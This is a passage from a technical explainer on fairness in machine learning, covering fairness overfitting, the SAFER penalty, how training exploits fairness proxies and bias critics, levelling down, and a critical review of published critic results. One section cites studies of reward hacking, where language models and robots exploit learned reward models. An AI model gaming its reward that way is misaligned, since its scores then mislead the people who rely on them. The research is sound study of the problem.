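All of these methods aim for fairness on the data in hand, so a model can be fair on the data used for debiasing but unfair on new data. This is called fairness overfitting. Intra-processing is especially prone to it because it often uses a small validation set, as the X-ray results mentioned earlier suggest. Savani and colleagues struggled to keep their networks' test bias below the limit on tabular data, which they attributed to having too few rows. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, helped.

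Some of the gap between old and new data is sampling error. On 1,000 people in equal groups with an approval rate of one half, SPD has a standard error of 0.032, so a classifier with a measured SPD of zero could easily have a true SPD of 0.05. To rule out a bias of that size with 95% confidence, the lender would need about 1,540 people for SPD and about 6,150 for EOD. These figures assume data not used in training. If the classifier was trained to bring the measured bias to zero on the same people, part of its apparent fairness comes from fitting their peculiarities, and the true bias can be larger.

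Laakom and colleagues measured this on COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained neural networks in the ordinary way and with three fairness penalties, then compared the difference in average outputs between men and women on the training data with the same difference on the test data. Every method was less fair on the test data, most noticeably when there was little training data. Some penalties slightly reduced the gap between training and test, but others increased it, sometimes to twice the gap under ordinary training.

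They also derive an upper limit on the expected gap. In its simplest form, for n people in groups of fixed sizes n₀ and n₁, it is

expected gap ≤ √(n/2 × I) × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))

Here I is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training data. It measures how much the weights reveal about the particular people in the training set, so it is large for a network that memorises them. The last factor depends only on the group sizes. With 1,000 people and I = 1, the limit is 0.09 for two equal groups and 0.45 for groups of 50 and 950. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome.

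The mutual information for a whole network is very hard to compute. Laakom and colleagues therefore pair up the examples and toss a coin to decide which one of each pair goes into training. They then calculate how much can be learned about the coin tosses from the difference in measured unfairness between the two halves. If nothing can be learned, the model is no fairer on its training data than on the rest. This version of the limit involves a single number instead of millions of weights, and on COMPAS it closely tracked the measured gap.

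Since the limit is lowest for groups of equal size, they tried drawing half of every minibatch from each group. The table shows the resulting difference in average outputs between women and men on COMPAS test data.

| Penalty | 250 training examples, ordinary → balanced | 2,500 training examples, ordinary → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average outputs | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.026 → 0.003 |
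| HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.008 |

A third method, Prejudice Remover, improved much less, from 0.136 to 0.126 with 2,500 examples. Balancing reduces minibatch noise. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, it cuts the standard error of SPD on 64 people from 0.29 to 0.125. But it adds no new people, so if a training set of 250 has 25 women, a balanced minibatch of 64 would need 32 women, more than the set contains.

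The lowest figures also need caution because they are calculated from model outputs and the comparison doesn't report accuracy. With 2,500 people split into two equal groups, a fair classifier that approved half of them would show an average absolute SPD of 0.016 by chance. A difference of 0.003 suggests that the balanced model's outputs varied little from person to person, which would also make them less useful for prediction.

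### Penalising only what chance cannot explain

Larger or balanced minibatches do not solve the noise problem when there are many small subgroups, because the whole dataset may contain only a handful of people from each. SAFER therefore penalises only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain, called the significant excess. It compares each subgroup with everyone else and computes a 95% confidence interval for the gap. The significant excess is zero if the interval contains zero, and otherwise it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval.

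The lender's classifier has an EOD of −0.10, measured on 40 women and 50 men who repaid. The standard error is 0.092, so the interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.08 and the excess is zero. With ten times as many borrowers and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.157 to −0.043 and the excess would be 0.043.

This rule uses yes-or-no decisions, so training needs a smooth version. In each epoch, SAFER does the following for every subgroup:

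1. It adds up the smoothed approvals over the entire training set, because minibatch counts would be too unstable.
2. It computes a likelihood-ratio statistic Λ, which measures how much better two separate approval rates explain these counts than one shared rate. √Λ is roughly the gap divided by its standard error.
3. It sets the threshold at 1.96 × |gap|/√Λ, and treats this as a constant when computing the gradient, so that training cannot lower the penalty by inflating the error estimate.
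4. It penalises the amount by which |gap| exceeds the threshold, using a smooth curve instead of a sharp corner.

The curve scales the subgroup's gradient to half its full strength at the threshold and to less than 1% at 0.05 below it. A small extra term, proportional to √Λ, is not scaled by the curve. Without this term, training on COMPAS stalled at an average excess of about 0.06, compared with 0.018 for the full method.

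*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports the gate's clearest benefit on a German credit dataset with 500 training examples and 32 subgroups, where the data gave almost no evidence of disparity in the ordinary model. As the penalty weight rose to 20, SAFER's cross-entropy stayed at about 0.53. Without the gate, it rose to 0.69, the level of random guessing, because the penalty was acting on noise.

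The paper also compares SAFER with a plain penalty on the squared difference in average scores. The table gives the lowest test cross-entropy at which each method halved the average excess in true positive rates.

| Dataset | Training examples | Subgroups | SAFER | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4,522 | 228 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 500 | 32 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
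| Taiwanese credit | 15,000 | 285 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US health coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did better on all five, but only the census result is a large improvement, and the measure is the same excess that SAFER trains to reduce. The gate also doesn't explain all of the improvement. Removing it made no difference on COMPAS and worsened predictions on the census data only at penalty weights above 1.

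A simulation isolates the effect of noise more directly. The true positive rate was 0.85 in a large reference group and 0.70 in 24 smaller subgroups. Twelve of those subgroups had only about six people with a positive outcome in the training data, and the table shows the average absolute gap in those 12. The three penalised models had similar prediction quality.

| Training | Gap on training data | Gap on new data |
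|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| Squared penalty | 0.095 | 0.163 |
| SAFER without the gate | 0.094 | 0.172 |
| SAFER | 0.087 | 0.129 |

All three penalties roughly halved the gap on the training data. On new data, SAFER kept almost three quarters of that improvement, while the two penalties without a gate kept less than half because of fairness overfitting. SAFER's remaining gap is close to the noise floor, since even a fair classifier with a true positive rate of 0.85 would show an average gap of about 0.11 in a group of six people. In the four largest subgroups, the remaining excess was 2.3 percentage points for SAFER and more than 4 for the other two penalties. The paper calls its evidence for the gate's advantage in this simulation directional because it comes from only ten runs.

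The gate's main drawback is that it can miss real disadvantages in small groups. In a related simulation with the same true gap of 0.15, the test detected the gap in 9% of subgroups with about 5 positive examples, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. When the test misses a real disparity, SAFER withholds most of the gradient that would reduce it. The gate also doesn't correct for testing many subgroups at once, so about 11 of the 228 subgroups in the census data would show a significant gap at the 5% level by chance even if the model were fair to all of them.

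A less strict confidence level would protect more small groups but would somewhat reduce prediction quality. The paper advises auditors to publish the raw gaps and group sizes alongside the excess, and to treat a subgroup with zero excess as unresolved rather than fairly treated. For groups too small to test, it recommends collecting more data, pooling similar groups, or examining the decision procedure.

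## How training can exploit a proxy

Gradient descent adjusts a model to lower the proxy, which can fall either because the decisions become fairer or because the proxy understates their unfairness by more. So although sampling noise makes a proxy too low about as often as too high, training favours the errors that make it too low. Training exploits a proxy when it lowers the proxy by widening the proxy gap (the actual measure minus the proxy) instead of making the decisions more equal.

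Suppose 1,000 classifiers all have an SPD of 0.20, and a proxy estimates each SPD with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.05. The proxy is usually close for a classifier picked at random. But if a developer picks the classifier with the lowest proxy value, that value will average about 0.04, which is within the usual tolerance of 0.05, even though the classifier's SPD is still 0.20. With only 10 classifiers, the lowest value would average about 0.12. Gradient descent has a similar effect, since each step lowers the proxy whether or not the decisions improve.

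Training cannot exploit some errors in a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so using it to choose the best of many does no harm. A constant error matters more in fairness training, where the target is zero. If a proxy understates every SPD by 0.10, bringing the proxy to zero leaves an actual SPD of 0.10. But this error does not grow with further training, and one measurement of the actual SPD is enough to correct it.

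*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies models trained on imperfect rewards and distinguishes harmful reward errors from harmless ones. The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one. Giving a bad output a middling score can also be harmful, because training may stall near that output. Training with a fairness penalty could similarly stall near an unfair classifier if the penalty underestimates its bias.

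### Pushing a few people to extreme scores

The linear formula, which compares the groups' average log-odds, is easy to exploit because log-odds have no upper limit. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Everyone approved has log-odds of 1 and everyone refused has log-odds of −1. The SPD is −0.20, and the difference in average log-odds is −0.40. If training raises four approved women from 1 to 11, the women's average rises by 0.40 and the formula reaches zero without any change in who is approved.

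This does not necessarily make the predictions worse on the training data. The cross-entropy for each of the four women falls from 0.31 to almost zero if she repaid, but rises from 1.3 to 11 if she defaulted. Training therefore favours extreme scores for people whose outcomes the model already predicts confidently and correctly, and there are many such people when a flexible model has memorised its training data.

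Lohaus and colleagues found results consistent with this in US census income data. They trained classifiers with curved boundaries on 1,000 people and varied the fairness limit on the linear formula and the strength of a penalty on model complexity. A stricter fairness limit reduced the SPD when the complexity penalty was strong but had no effect when it was weak. They attribute this to complex models satisfying the limit by changing the outputs for a few selected people, which barely affects accuracy or approval rates.

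Yao and colleagues looked at the outputs for people unusually far from the boundary, whom they call large-margin points. These made up more than 5% of the test set in the census and reoffending data, but less than 1% in the bank marketing data. Almost all of them had positive predictions. Yao and colleagues used linear classifiers both with and without a fairness constraint, so the extreme outputs don't prove that training exploited the proxy, but they show that a small share of people can have a large influence on an unbounded formula.

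### Bounded formulas and their cost

The usual reply is to use a curve that levels off. Yao and colleagues propose the general sigmoid,

G(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × d))

where d is the distance from the boundary or, in the lender's case, the log-odds. A larger w makes the curve steeper, as a lower temperature does for a sigmoid of the score. With w = 1, G is the ordinary score. The table shows how each formula responds when training raises some of the approved women's log-odds to 11.

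| What replaces the decision | Before | Four women raised | All 30 approved women raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual SPD) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Log-odds | −0.40 | 0.00 | +2.60 |
| General sigmoid, w = 1 | −0.092 | −0.082 | −0.012 |
| General sigmoid, w = 5 | −0.197 | −0.197 | −0.195 |

Limiting each person's influence is not enough by itself. With w = 1, changing four people's scores can no longer satisfy the formula, but raising the scores of all 30 approved women removes 87% of the measured difference without approving any more loans. With w = 5, these women already count as almost fully approved, so raising their scores further barely reduces the measured difference.

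In experiments on the same three datasets, Yao and colleagues found that the general sigmoid produced fairer classifiers than three unbounded formulas did, with less variation between runs. The drawback is a weaker gradient. For people with log-odds of 1 or −1, the slope of G is 0.20 at w = 1, 0.033 at w = 5 and 0.00000004 at w = 20. Yao and colleagues therefore advise against a very large w. They argue that a moderate w is enough if few people are close to the boundary, since each person there adds little to the possible error. In a group of 100, one person can add at most 0.005.

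That argument fails if training moves many people close to the boundary. At w = 5, a woman with log-odds of −0.01 is refused, but the formula counts her as 49% approved. If training raised 41 of the refused women to this level, the formula would give almost zero while the SPD stayed at −0.20. These women would have scores of 0.4975, so lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.49 would approve all of them and change the SPD to +0.21.

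The proxy gap before training is therefore a poor guide to the gap afterwards. For this reason, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) considers how large the gap can be once the model is trained.

### Lowering a penalty by raising the uncertainty

Training can also exploit a penalty that accounts for sampling noise. One such penalty is the Wald statistic, which is the gap between the groups' approval rates divided by its estimated standard error. Training can lower this ratio by shrinking the gap or by increasing the standard error. The standard error of an approval rate is largest when the rate is 50%, so moving both groups' rates towards 50% lowers the penalty for a gap of the same size.

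For example, suppose 100 women and 100 men repaid their loans, and the classifier approves 80% of these women and 90% of these men. The gap is 0.10, the standard error is 0.05 and the Wald statistic is 2.0, just above the 1.96 needed for significance. If training lowers the rates to 44% and 56%, the gap grows to 0.12, but the standard error grows to 0.07 and the statistic falls to 1.7. The penalty would fall, although the gap is wider and the classifier rejects 70 more people who repaid. The ordinary loss would usually prevent such a large change, but smaller changes in the same direction also lower the statistic.

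SAFER, the training method that penalises only disparities too large to be noise, uses a likelihood-ratio statistic Λ instead. Changing the statistic does not remove the incentive by itself, because √Λ also falls from 2.0 to 1.7 in this example. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* argues that the change does remove the incentive, because Λ contains no estimated standard error.

SAFER penalises only the gap's excess over a threshold. Its stopped gradient treats this threshold as a constant when computing slopes, so only a smaller gap lowers the penalty within a single update. In the paper's example, the gap is 1 and the threshold is always twice the gap. One step reduces the gap to 0.9 with the stopped gradient, but increases it to 1.1 without it, because the threshold then rises faster than the gap and the excess falls. The small extra term in SAFER's loss, which is proportional to √Λ, has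 no stopped gradient, so there is still some incentive to lower the loss without narrowing the gap.

The program recomputes the threshold after each update, so the threshold could still drift upwards during training. The average threshold instead fell from 0.281 to 0.269 on the census data and from 0.128 to 0.110 on COMPAS, although thresholds for individual subgroups can rise.

Inflating the error estimate has been shown to be possible, but when a model in the paper was trained directly on the Wald statistic, the measured problem was the opposite. In tiny subgroups, predicted rates close to 0 or 1 made the estimated standard error collapse, so the statistic became enormous. Among subgroups with fewer than 10 positive examples, it reached about 40 times √Λ in the most extreme cases. These subgroups made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty, so training concentrated on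 a few groups with very little data. In subgroups with more than 300 positive examples, the average excess disparity was 0.021, compared with 0.003 for SAFER at a similar prediction quality, close to that of the ordinary model.

### How a classifier could fool a bias critic

Smooth formulas have known weaknesses, but the errors of a bias critic depend on what it has learned. The argument that training will exploit them has three premises:

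1. The critic is accurate only for features similar to those it was trained on.
2. Each classifier update changes the features.
3. The updates favour changes that lower the critic's predicted bias.

If all three premises are true, the features will tend to move to places where the critic underestimates the bias. The second premise follows from the algorithm, because the critic's input comes from layers that training adjusts. The third holds only while the predicted bias is above the level at which the penalty starts (0.04 in the earlier example). Below that level, the penalty no longer pushes the features toward the critic's errors.

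The first premise is the least certain, but we can easily construct a case where it holds. Suppose a critic predicts a bias of 0.3 × u, where u is an average of the features. For the current classifier, u is 0.8 and the prediction is a correct 0.24. Now suppose the earlier layers shrink every feature to an eighth of its size while the last layer's weights become eight times larger. Every score and decision stays the same, so the actual bias is still 0.24, but u falls to 0.1 and the predicted bias to 0.03. The penalty switches off. The critic's gradient pushes the features to shrink, and the ordinary loss pushes the last layer's weights to grow in response.

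Savani and colleagues changed networks' weights at random and found that linear models predicted the resulting networks' SPD well. This does not settle whether the first premise holds in practice, because training does not change weights at random, and the linear models took the weight changes as input rather than the features.

### Does retraining the critic solve the problem?

However, Savani and colleagues' method keeps updating the critic, alternating m critic steps with m′ classifier steps. After the features shrink, the next round of critic training pairs the smaller features with the measured bias of 0.24, so the critic can learn to multiply u by 2.4 instead of 0.3.

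How well this works depends on both numbers. Suppose, as a bad case, that each classifier step lowers the prediction by 0.01 without changing the actual bias, and that each critic step removes 10% of the critic's remaining error. After many rounds, the error settles into a cycle:

| Critic steps m | Classifier steps m′ | Error after the critic's turn | Error after the classifier's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
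| 5 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

More critic steps remove the errors left over from earlier rounds, but they cannot stop new ones from building up during the classifier's turn. Even if the critic were perfect at the start of each turn, five classifier steps would produce an error of 0.05. Reducing m′ limits this buildup directly but requires more critic training for each improvement to the classifier.

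Noise also sets a lower limit on m. With minibatches of 128, equal groups and approval rates of one half, each measured SPD has a standard error of 0.09. Averaging over five critic steps reduces this to 0.04, which is still too high to detect an error of 0.05 reliably. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 78 minibatches. detoxai's default of five iterations each looks risky by this calculation, although an actual critic also keeps what it learned in earlier rounds.

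Savani and colleagues do not give values for m and m′ or compare the critic's predictions with the actual bias during fine-tuning. No published study appears to have made this comparison during training. *Estimating and Improving Fairness with Adversarial Learning* compared predicted and measured SPD on test batches, but not as the classifier trained. It is therefore unknown whether classifiers exploit bias critics in practice.

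The closest evidence of such exploitation is ambiguous. Marcinkevičs and colleagues found that critic-based fine-tuning worked poorly on chest X-rays, which they attributed to overfitting the validation data, probably because the critic has many learnable parameters. A classifier that overfits has low actual bias on the validation data but high actual bias on new patients, whereas one that exploits the critic already has high actual bias on the validation data while the critic predicts low bias.

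Savani and colleagues' algorithm has one safeguard against exploitation: it uses the actual bias on the validation data to choose the threshold at the end of each round. Exploiting the critic would waste training time, but the developer could still see that the resulting classifier was unfair.

### Evidence from other learned objectives

Researchers have measured this kind of failure in other fields where a network learns the training objective. The closest case is a toy experiment in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022). It used a network with random weights as the actual metric and trained a second network to imitate its values by least squares, much as a bias critic imitates SPD. When the researchers adjusted the input data to improve the second network's output, the actual metric got worse.

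To address this, they trained the second network to rank cases correctly instead of matching the metric's values, which worked much better in the same experiment. They also penalised the network for slopes far from 1, because the slopes otherwise changed too abruptly. Both ideas could help a bias critic, but a critic trained only on rankings would not fit Savani and colleagues' loss, because it could show which of two minibatches was more biased but not whether either was within the tolerance of 0.05.

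More recent examples come from language models, which developers often train on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would consider an answer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training moves the language model towards answers for which the reward model has little data, which is the same mechanism as in the critic argument. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score came from a checklist of criteria, and a separate score served as the standard. On medical questions, the separate score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

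Repeatedly updating a reward model with new human feedback slows the divergence, but the gains shrink each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also adapts the reward model to the language model's internal features as they change, so that training can't keep exploiting a fixed pattern. One reward model, for example, had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. A bias critic already takes internal features as input, so its remaining protection has to come from frequent retraining.

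*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes another partial remedy: training several reward models and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A developer could similarly train several bias critics and penalise the largest prediction. To avoid the penalty without reducing bias, the classifier would then have to rely on features that mislead all of them, though critics trained on the same data may share the same errors.

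These results are only analogies. Training usually keeps pushing a reward up however high it gets, whereas the fairness penalty switches off inside the tolerance. New human feedback is also expensive, but a program can measure SPD on the whole validation set in one pass. Exploitation of a bias critic should therefore be easier to detect and correct.

### Equal totals that hide unequal subgroups

Even a perfect proxy would not prevent every unwanted result, because a classifier can satisfy the actual measure while treating people unequally. The signed average of two gaps, which can cancel, is one example. Subgroups are another. Suppose there are equally many people in each of the four subgroups below, with these approval rates:

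| | Ethnic group X | Ethnic group Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Men | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The SPD is zero between women and men and between the two ethnic groups, but women in group Y are approved 40 percentage points less often than women in group X. A penalty on the two overall gaps would already be at its minimum, so the ordinary loss alone would determine how approvals are distributed within each group.

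An overall improvement can hide a problem that training makes worse. In a robotics experiment in *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on a learned visual reward succeeded at their tasks more often, but one type of failure became more common. The researchers could see this because they measured both outcomes in the simulator, independently of the reward.

Fairness training can also leave subgroups with larger disparities than ordinary training does. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports an average excess disparity across subgroups in the census data of 0.020 for the ordinary network and 0.034 for Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach at its best setting. The methods did not all use the same kind of model, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

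The direct fix is to include the subgroups in the penalty, as SAFER and Kim and colleagues' discriminator do. With 50 people in each subgroup, the 40-point gap in the example would be more than four times its standard error. With five people in each, the standard error would be 29 points, and the gap could easily be chance. An attempt to protect every subgroup will therefore run short of data long before the optimiser becomes the limit.

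### Equality by making the better-off group worse off

A classifier can also close a gap by levelling down, that is, by lowering the higher rate. The lender's original table had true positive rates of 0.70 for women and 0.80 for men, and 150 of the 200 decisions were correct. The lender could remove the gap in either of two ways:

| Change | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | EOD | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
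| None | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 150 |
| Approve ten more women, four of whom would repay | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 148 |
| Refuse nine more men, five of whom would repay | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 149 |

Refusing the men gives the same EOD and one more correct decision, so a developer who judged classifiers by EOD and accuracy would prefer it. But it denies loans to five men who would have repaid them, without giving a loan to any additional women.

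Real classifiers show signs of this. When Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained against an attribute adversary, the gap in true positive rates narrowed mainly because the men's rate fell. In the extreme case, a classifier gives everyone the same decision, so its SPD and EOD are zero. On the US census data, Lohaus and colleagues found that every method with a low SPD ended up close to such a classifier. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, a guide to training against an attribute adversary, warns that the classifier and adversary can get stuck favouring one class. It recommends training slowly, keeping the two losses balanced and monitoring accuracy on validation data.

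Balanced accuracy helps against the extreme case, because a classifier that gives everyone the same decision scores only 0.50. It is less useful against partial levelling down. In the table, approving the women scores 0.745 and refusing the men scores 0.741, so balanced accuracy barely separates them. A more direct remedy is to set a lower limit for each group, such as a true positive rate of at least 0.80 for men and 0.75 for women. Gradient descent can use smooth formulas for these limits, and the program can raise each penalty weight according to the actual rates. The limits may reduce accuracy, and there may be no available classifier that satisfies them all.

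A fall in the better-off group's approval rate can correct an error if the group was receiving loans that its members could not repay. The developer cannot tell from the gap alone whether the model is refusing those loans or refusing people who would have repaid, so the developer has to look at each group's true and false positive rates separately.

### Checks that would reveal exploitation

A developer can test for these problems with a few measurements:

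1. **Follow the proxy and the actual measure together.** After each round, compute both on the full validation set. If the proxy falls while the actual measure stays the same, training is probably exploiting the proxy. A constant difference points to ordinary inaccuracy instead.
2. **Measure the finished classifier on fresh data.** These data must have played no part in training, choosing the threshold or selecting the model. If the developer repeatedly changes the model in response to the results, the data are no longer fresh.
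3. **Try nearby thresholds.** If 41 women score just below 0.50, the SPD changes from −0.20 to +0.21 when the threshold falls to 0.49. A plot of the scores would also show this cluster, as well as any unusually extreme scores.
4. **Report subgroup sizes and rates.** The rates should include both true and false positives, before and after debiasing, so that levelling down is visible. For small subgroups, confidence intervals show how little the data can establish.
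5. **Train a new critic.** Freeze the classifier, train a new critic on many minibatches of its features, and compare both critics' predictions with the measured bias on minibatches that neither has seen.

The threshold results for SAFER show why the third check needs a fixed model. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports tests at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and on the census data SAFER did at least as well as ordinary training at all of them. But the experiment retrained the model for each threshold, so it shows that the method works at different thresholds, not that a model trained for 0.5 would still be fair at 0.4. At some extreme thresholds, the models had almost no measured disparity because they gave nearly everyone the same decision.

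The new critic is useful mainly for finding the cause of a problem, since measuring the bias directly takes less computation. If the new critic is accurate and the old one predicts too little bias, the classifier has probably moved to features where the old critic fails, and retraining the critic more often should help. If both predict too little, the features may not contain enough information about group membership or outcomes for any critic to estimate the bias. More critic steps would not fix that, but giving the critic each person's group and true outcome as extra inputs might.

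## How the critic compares with simpler methods in experiments

Several research groups have measured the bias and accuracy of classifiers trained with a critic. The critic usually reduces the measured bias, but there is only weak evidence that it does so better than a simpler method, and in the largest independent test it did worse than one. Savani and colleagues ran the first comparison, in which the critic's closest competitors were two gradient-free searches. Other researchers have since compared it with smooth formulas, attribute adversaries and post-processing.

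### The original study

Savani and colleagues used three tabular datasets. Adult contains census income data on about 49,000 people, COMPAS covers about 10,000 defendants, and Bank covers about 45,000 customers whom a Portuguese bank phoned to sell them a deposit account. The protected attribute was sex or race in Adult and COMPAS, and being over 25 in Bank.

The classifier was a network with ten layers of 32 units. Savani and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points (seeds) and adjusted each debiasing method to run for about 30 minutes. A finished classifier's score was its balanced accuracy if its bias was below 0.05, and 0 otherwise. They reported the median of the five scores because a single failure would distort the mean. Their main plots leave out cases where the original network already had a bias below 0.05.

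Logistic regression was nearly as accurate as the neural network on Adult (85.2% against 85.5%) and more accurate on COMPAS (67.7% against 64.1%). A lender with similar data could therefore use a simpler model, for which methods such as SearchFair offer firmer guarantees.

### Two searches without gradients

Random perturbation, the simpler of the two baselines, works as follows:

1. Multiply every weight of the original network by its own random number, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.
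2. Find the threshold that gives the highest score on the validation data.
3. Save the weights and threshold if they beat the best so far.
4. Return to the original weights and repeat.

The method needs no proxy because it only compares values of the actual measure. It can work even on thousands of weights because it does not have to find one particular setting of them. If the random changes gave a network SPDs centered on −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the least biased of 100 attempts would have an SPD of about −0.07.

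Any network can score 0.50 on the validation data if the threshold is so high that the classifier approves nobody, so a score of 0.55 or 0.60 is a modest achievement.

Layer-wise optimisation replaces the random numbers with the tree-based search described earlier. It searches for better weights in one layer at a time, keeping the others unchanged, and returns the best of the resulting networks. The final network therefore differs from the original in only one layer. In a layer that connects 32 units to 32 others, the search has to set 1,056 numbers, including 32 constants.

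### Bias varies more than accuracy between seeds

Before debiasing anything, Savani and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset, changing only the seed. The table shows the mean and standard deviation.

| Data | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.855 ± 0.002 | −0.198 ± 0.011 | −0.082 ± 0.017 |
| Bank, age | 0.901 ± 0.002 | 0.047 ± 0.015 | −0.009 ± 0.051 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.669 ± 0.006 | 0.168 ± 0.016 | 0.194 ± 0.027 |

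Bias varies from about 3 times as much as accuracy on COMPAS to 25 times as much for EOD on Bank, although they conclude that it varies ten times as much. Bias varies more partly because accuracy is an average over everyone, while a bias measure can depend on a small group. In one common version of the Bank data, about one customer in 39 belongs to the smaller age group. With 9,000 test customers, changing one decision in that group would change its rate of positive decisions by 0.004 but overall accuracy by only 0.0001.

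The variation still affects how to test a debiasing method. If SPD on Bank follows a bell curve, almost 60% of these networks would be within the 0.05 limit before any debiasing, so a method could look successful because its network already met the limit. Adult is a better test in this respect. Its average SPD is more than 13 standard deviations beyond the limit, so retraining with new seeds, however often, would be unlikely to produce a network that meets it.

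### Tests for the reviewers

The conference reviewers were not convinced that the critic was worth the added complexity. One wrote that the more complex methods took longer and that their results were "not necessarily better" than those of random perturbation. In response, Savani and colleagues ran more experiments, including one with an attribute adversary adapted to fine-tune a trained network.

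These tests still used the objective from the earlier version of the paper, a weighted sum of bias and inaccuracy where lower is better. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise smiling and the protected attribute was race.

| Method | Adult: objective | Adult: bias | Adult: performance | CelebA: objective | CelebA: bias | CelebA: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
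| Original network | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.85 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Random perturbation | 0.053 | 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.91 |
| Layer-wise optimisation | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| Bias critic | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.91 |
| Attribute adversary | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.81 | – | – | – |

On Adult, random perturbation ranked first of the four methods and the attribute adversary last, but this order depends on the objective. The Adult figures are consistent with an objective that gives bias a weight of 0.75 and errors 0.25, which rewards reducing a bias of 0.025 to almost zero. Under the rule in the published paper, every bias below 0.05 is equally acceptable and only performance matters. The attribute adversary would then rank first with a performance of 0.81, followed by random perturbation with 0.79 and the critic with 0.76.

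The critic did worse when the team protected race and sex together on COMPAS. It left a bias of 0.14, while random perturbation reached 0.025 but had lower performance (0.56 against the critic's 0.61).

Savani and colleagues argued that the critic has an advantage on larger and more complex data, and that CelebA showed this clearly. The table supports this only slightly. Layer-wise optimisation failed completely on the photographs, but the critic reduced bias to just 0.002 below the level random perturbation reached, with the same performance to two decimal places. The original network's bias of 0.025 was also already within the limit of 0.05, so no method had much to correct.

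After reading these results, a second reviewer still saw "not much gain" over random perturbation. The conference accepted the paper. The meta-reviewer called the work "a simple idea that works" but asked for the results to be presented in a way that made comparison easier.

### The published results on photographs

The main evidence for the critic on complex data comes from the CelebA tables in the finished paper. Savani and colleagues started from ResNet-18, an image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection. They froze its convolutional layers and trained the rest on 40,000 photographs for ten epochs. The groups were people with lighter and darker skin, as labeled by a second network. The team discarded uncertain cases and checked 1,000 labels by hand.

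The full-length paper reports results for recognising whether a person looks young, and the conference version for recognising whether a person is smiling. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Young | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Random perturbation | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Layer-wise optimisation | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bias critic | 0.91 | 0.91 |
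| Reject option classification | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Equalised odds | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last three are post-processing methods. Reject option classification changes decisions for people in the disadvantaged group who score near the threshold. Equalised odds is the randomised adjustment that Hardt and colleagues proposed. The calibrated version also adds randomness by group, but is designed to keep the scores meaningful as probabilities.

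A score counts only if the bias is below 0.05, and Savani and colleagues crossed out those that failed. *Toward Unified Data and Algorithm Fairness via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, a later paper by Zhang, Bao and colleagues on a rival method, gives averages for CelebA that match the smiling column. It lists the original network, random perturbation and equalised odds as above the limit and the other methods as below it. The critic scores well above the other methods that meet the limit, which all score close to 0.50.

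But the figures have problems. The critic's three scores are 0.914, 0.917 and 0.905 in both versions of the paper, although the tasks differ and almost all the other scores changed. This match is very unlikely to be chance, so at least one set may be a copying error. The original smiling network scores 0.53 here, barely better than guessing, whereas the one tested for the reviewers scored 0.91.

The equalised odds scores are implausible too. That method uses only a person's group and the original decision, so it could raise a score from 0.53 to 0.98 only if skin tone almost determined who smiles, or if the original decisions were nearly always right in one group and nearly always wrong in the other. A calculation error is more likely. Marcinkevičs and colleagues used an implementation from the same toolkit, AIF360, and it lowered balanced accuracy in all their tests.

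Even if the critic's scores are correct, training for fairness does not explain why balanced accuracy for "young" rose from 0.82 to 0.91. The critic method also trains the classifier for accuracy on the validation photographs, and this extra training could account for the whole rise. Neither version of the paper reports results for fine-tuning on the same photographs without a critic, which would show how much the critic contributed.

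According to *Debiasing Facial Prediction Models with Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2020), a post by the researchers' company, Abacus.AI, the CelebA experiments measured bias by average odds difference. This measure is a signed average of two gaps, which can cancel each other out, so a value below 0.05 does not show that either gap is small.

### An independent test over 20 splits

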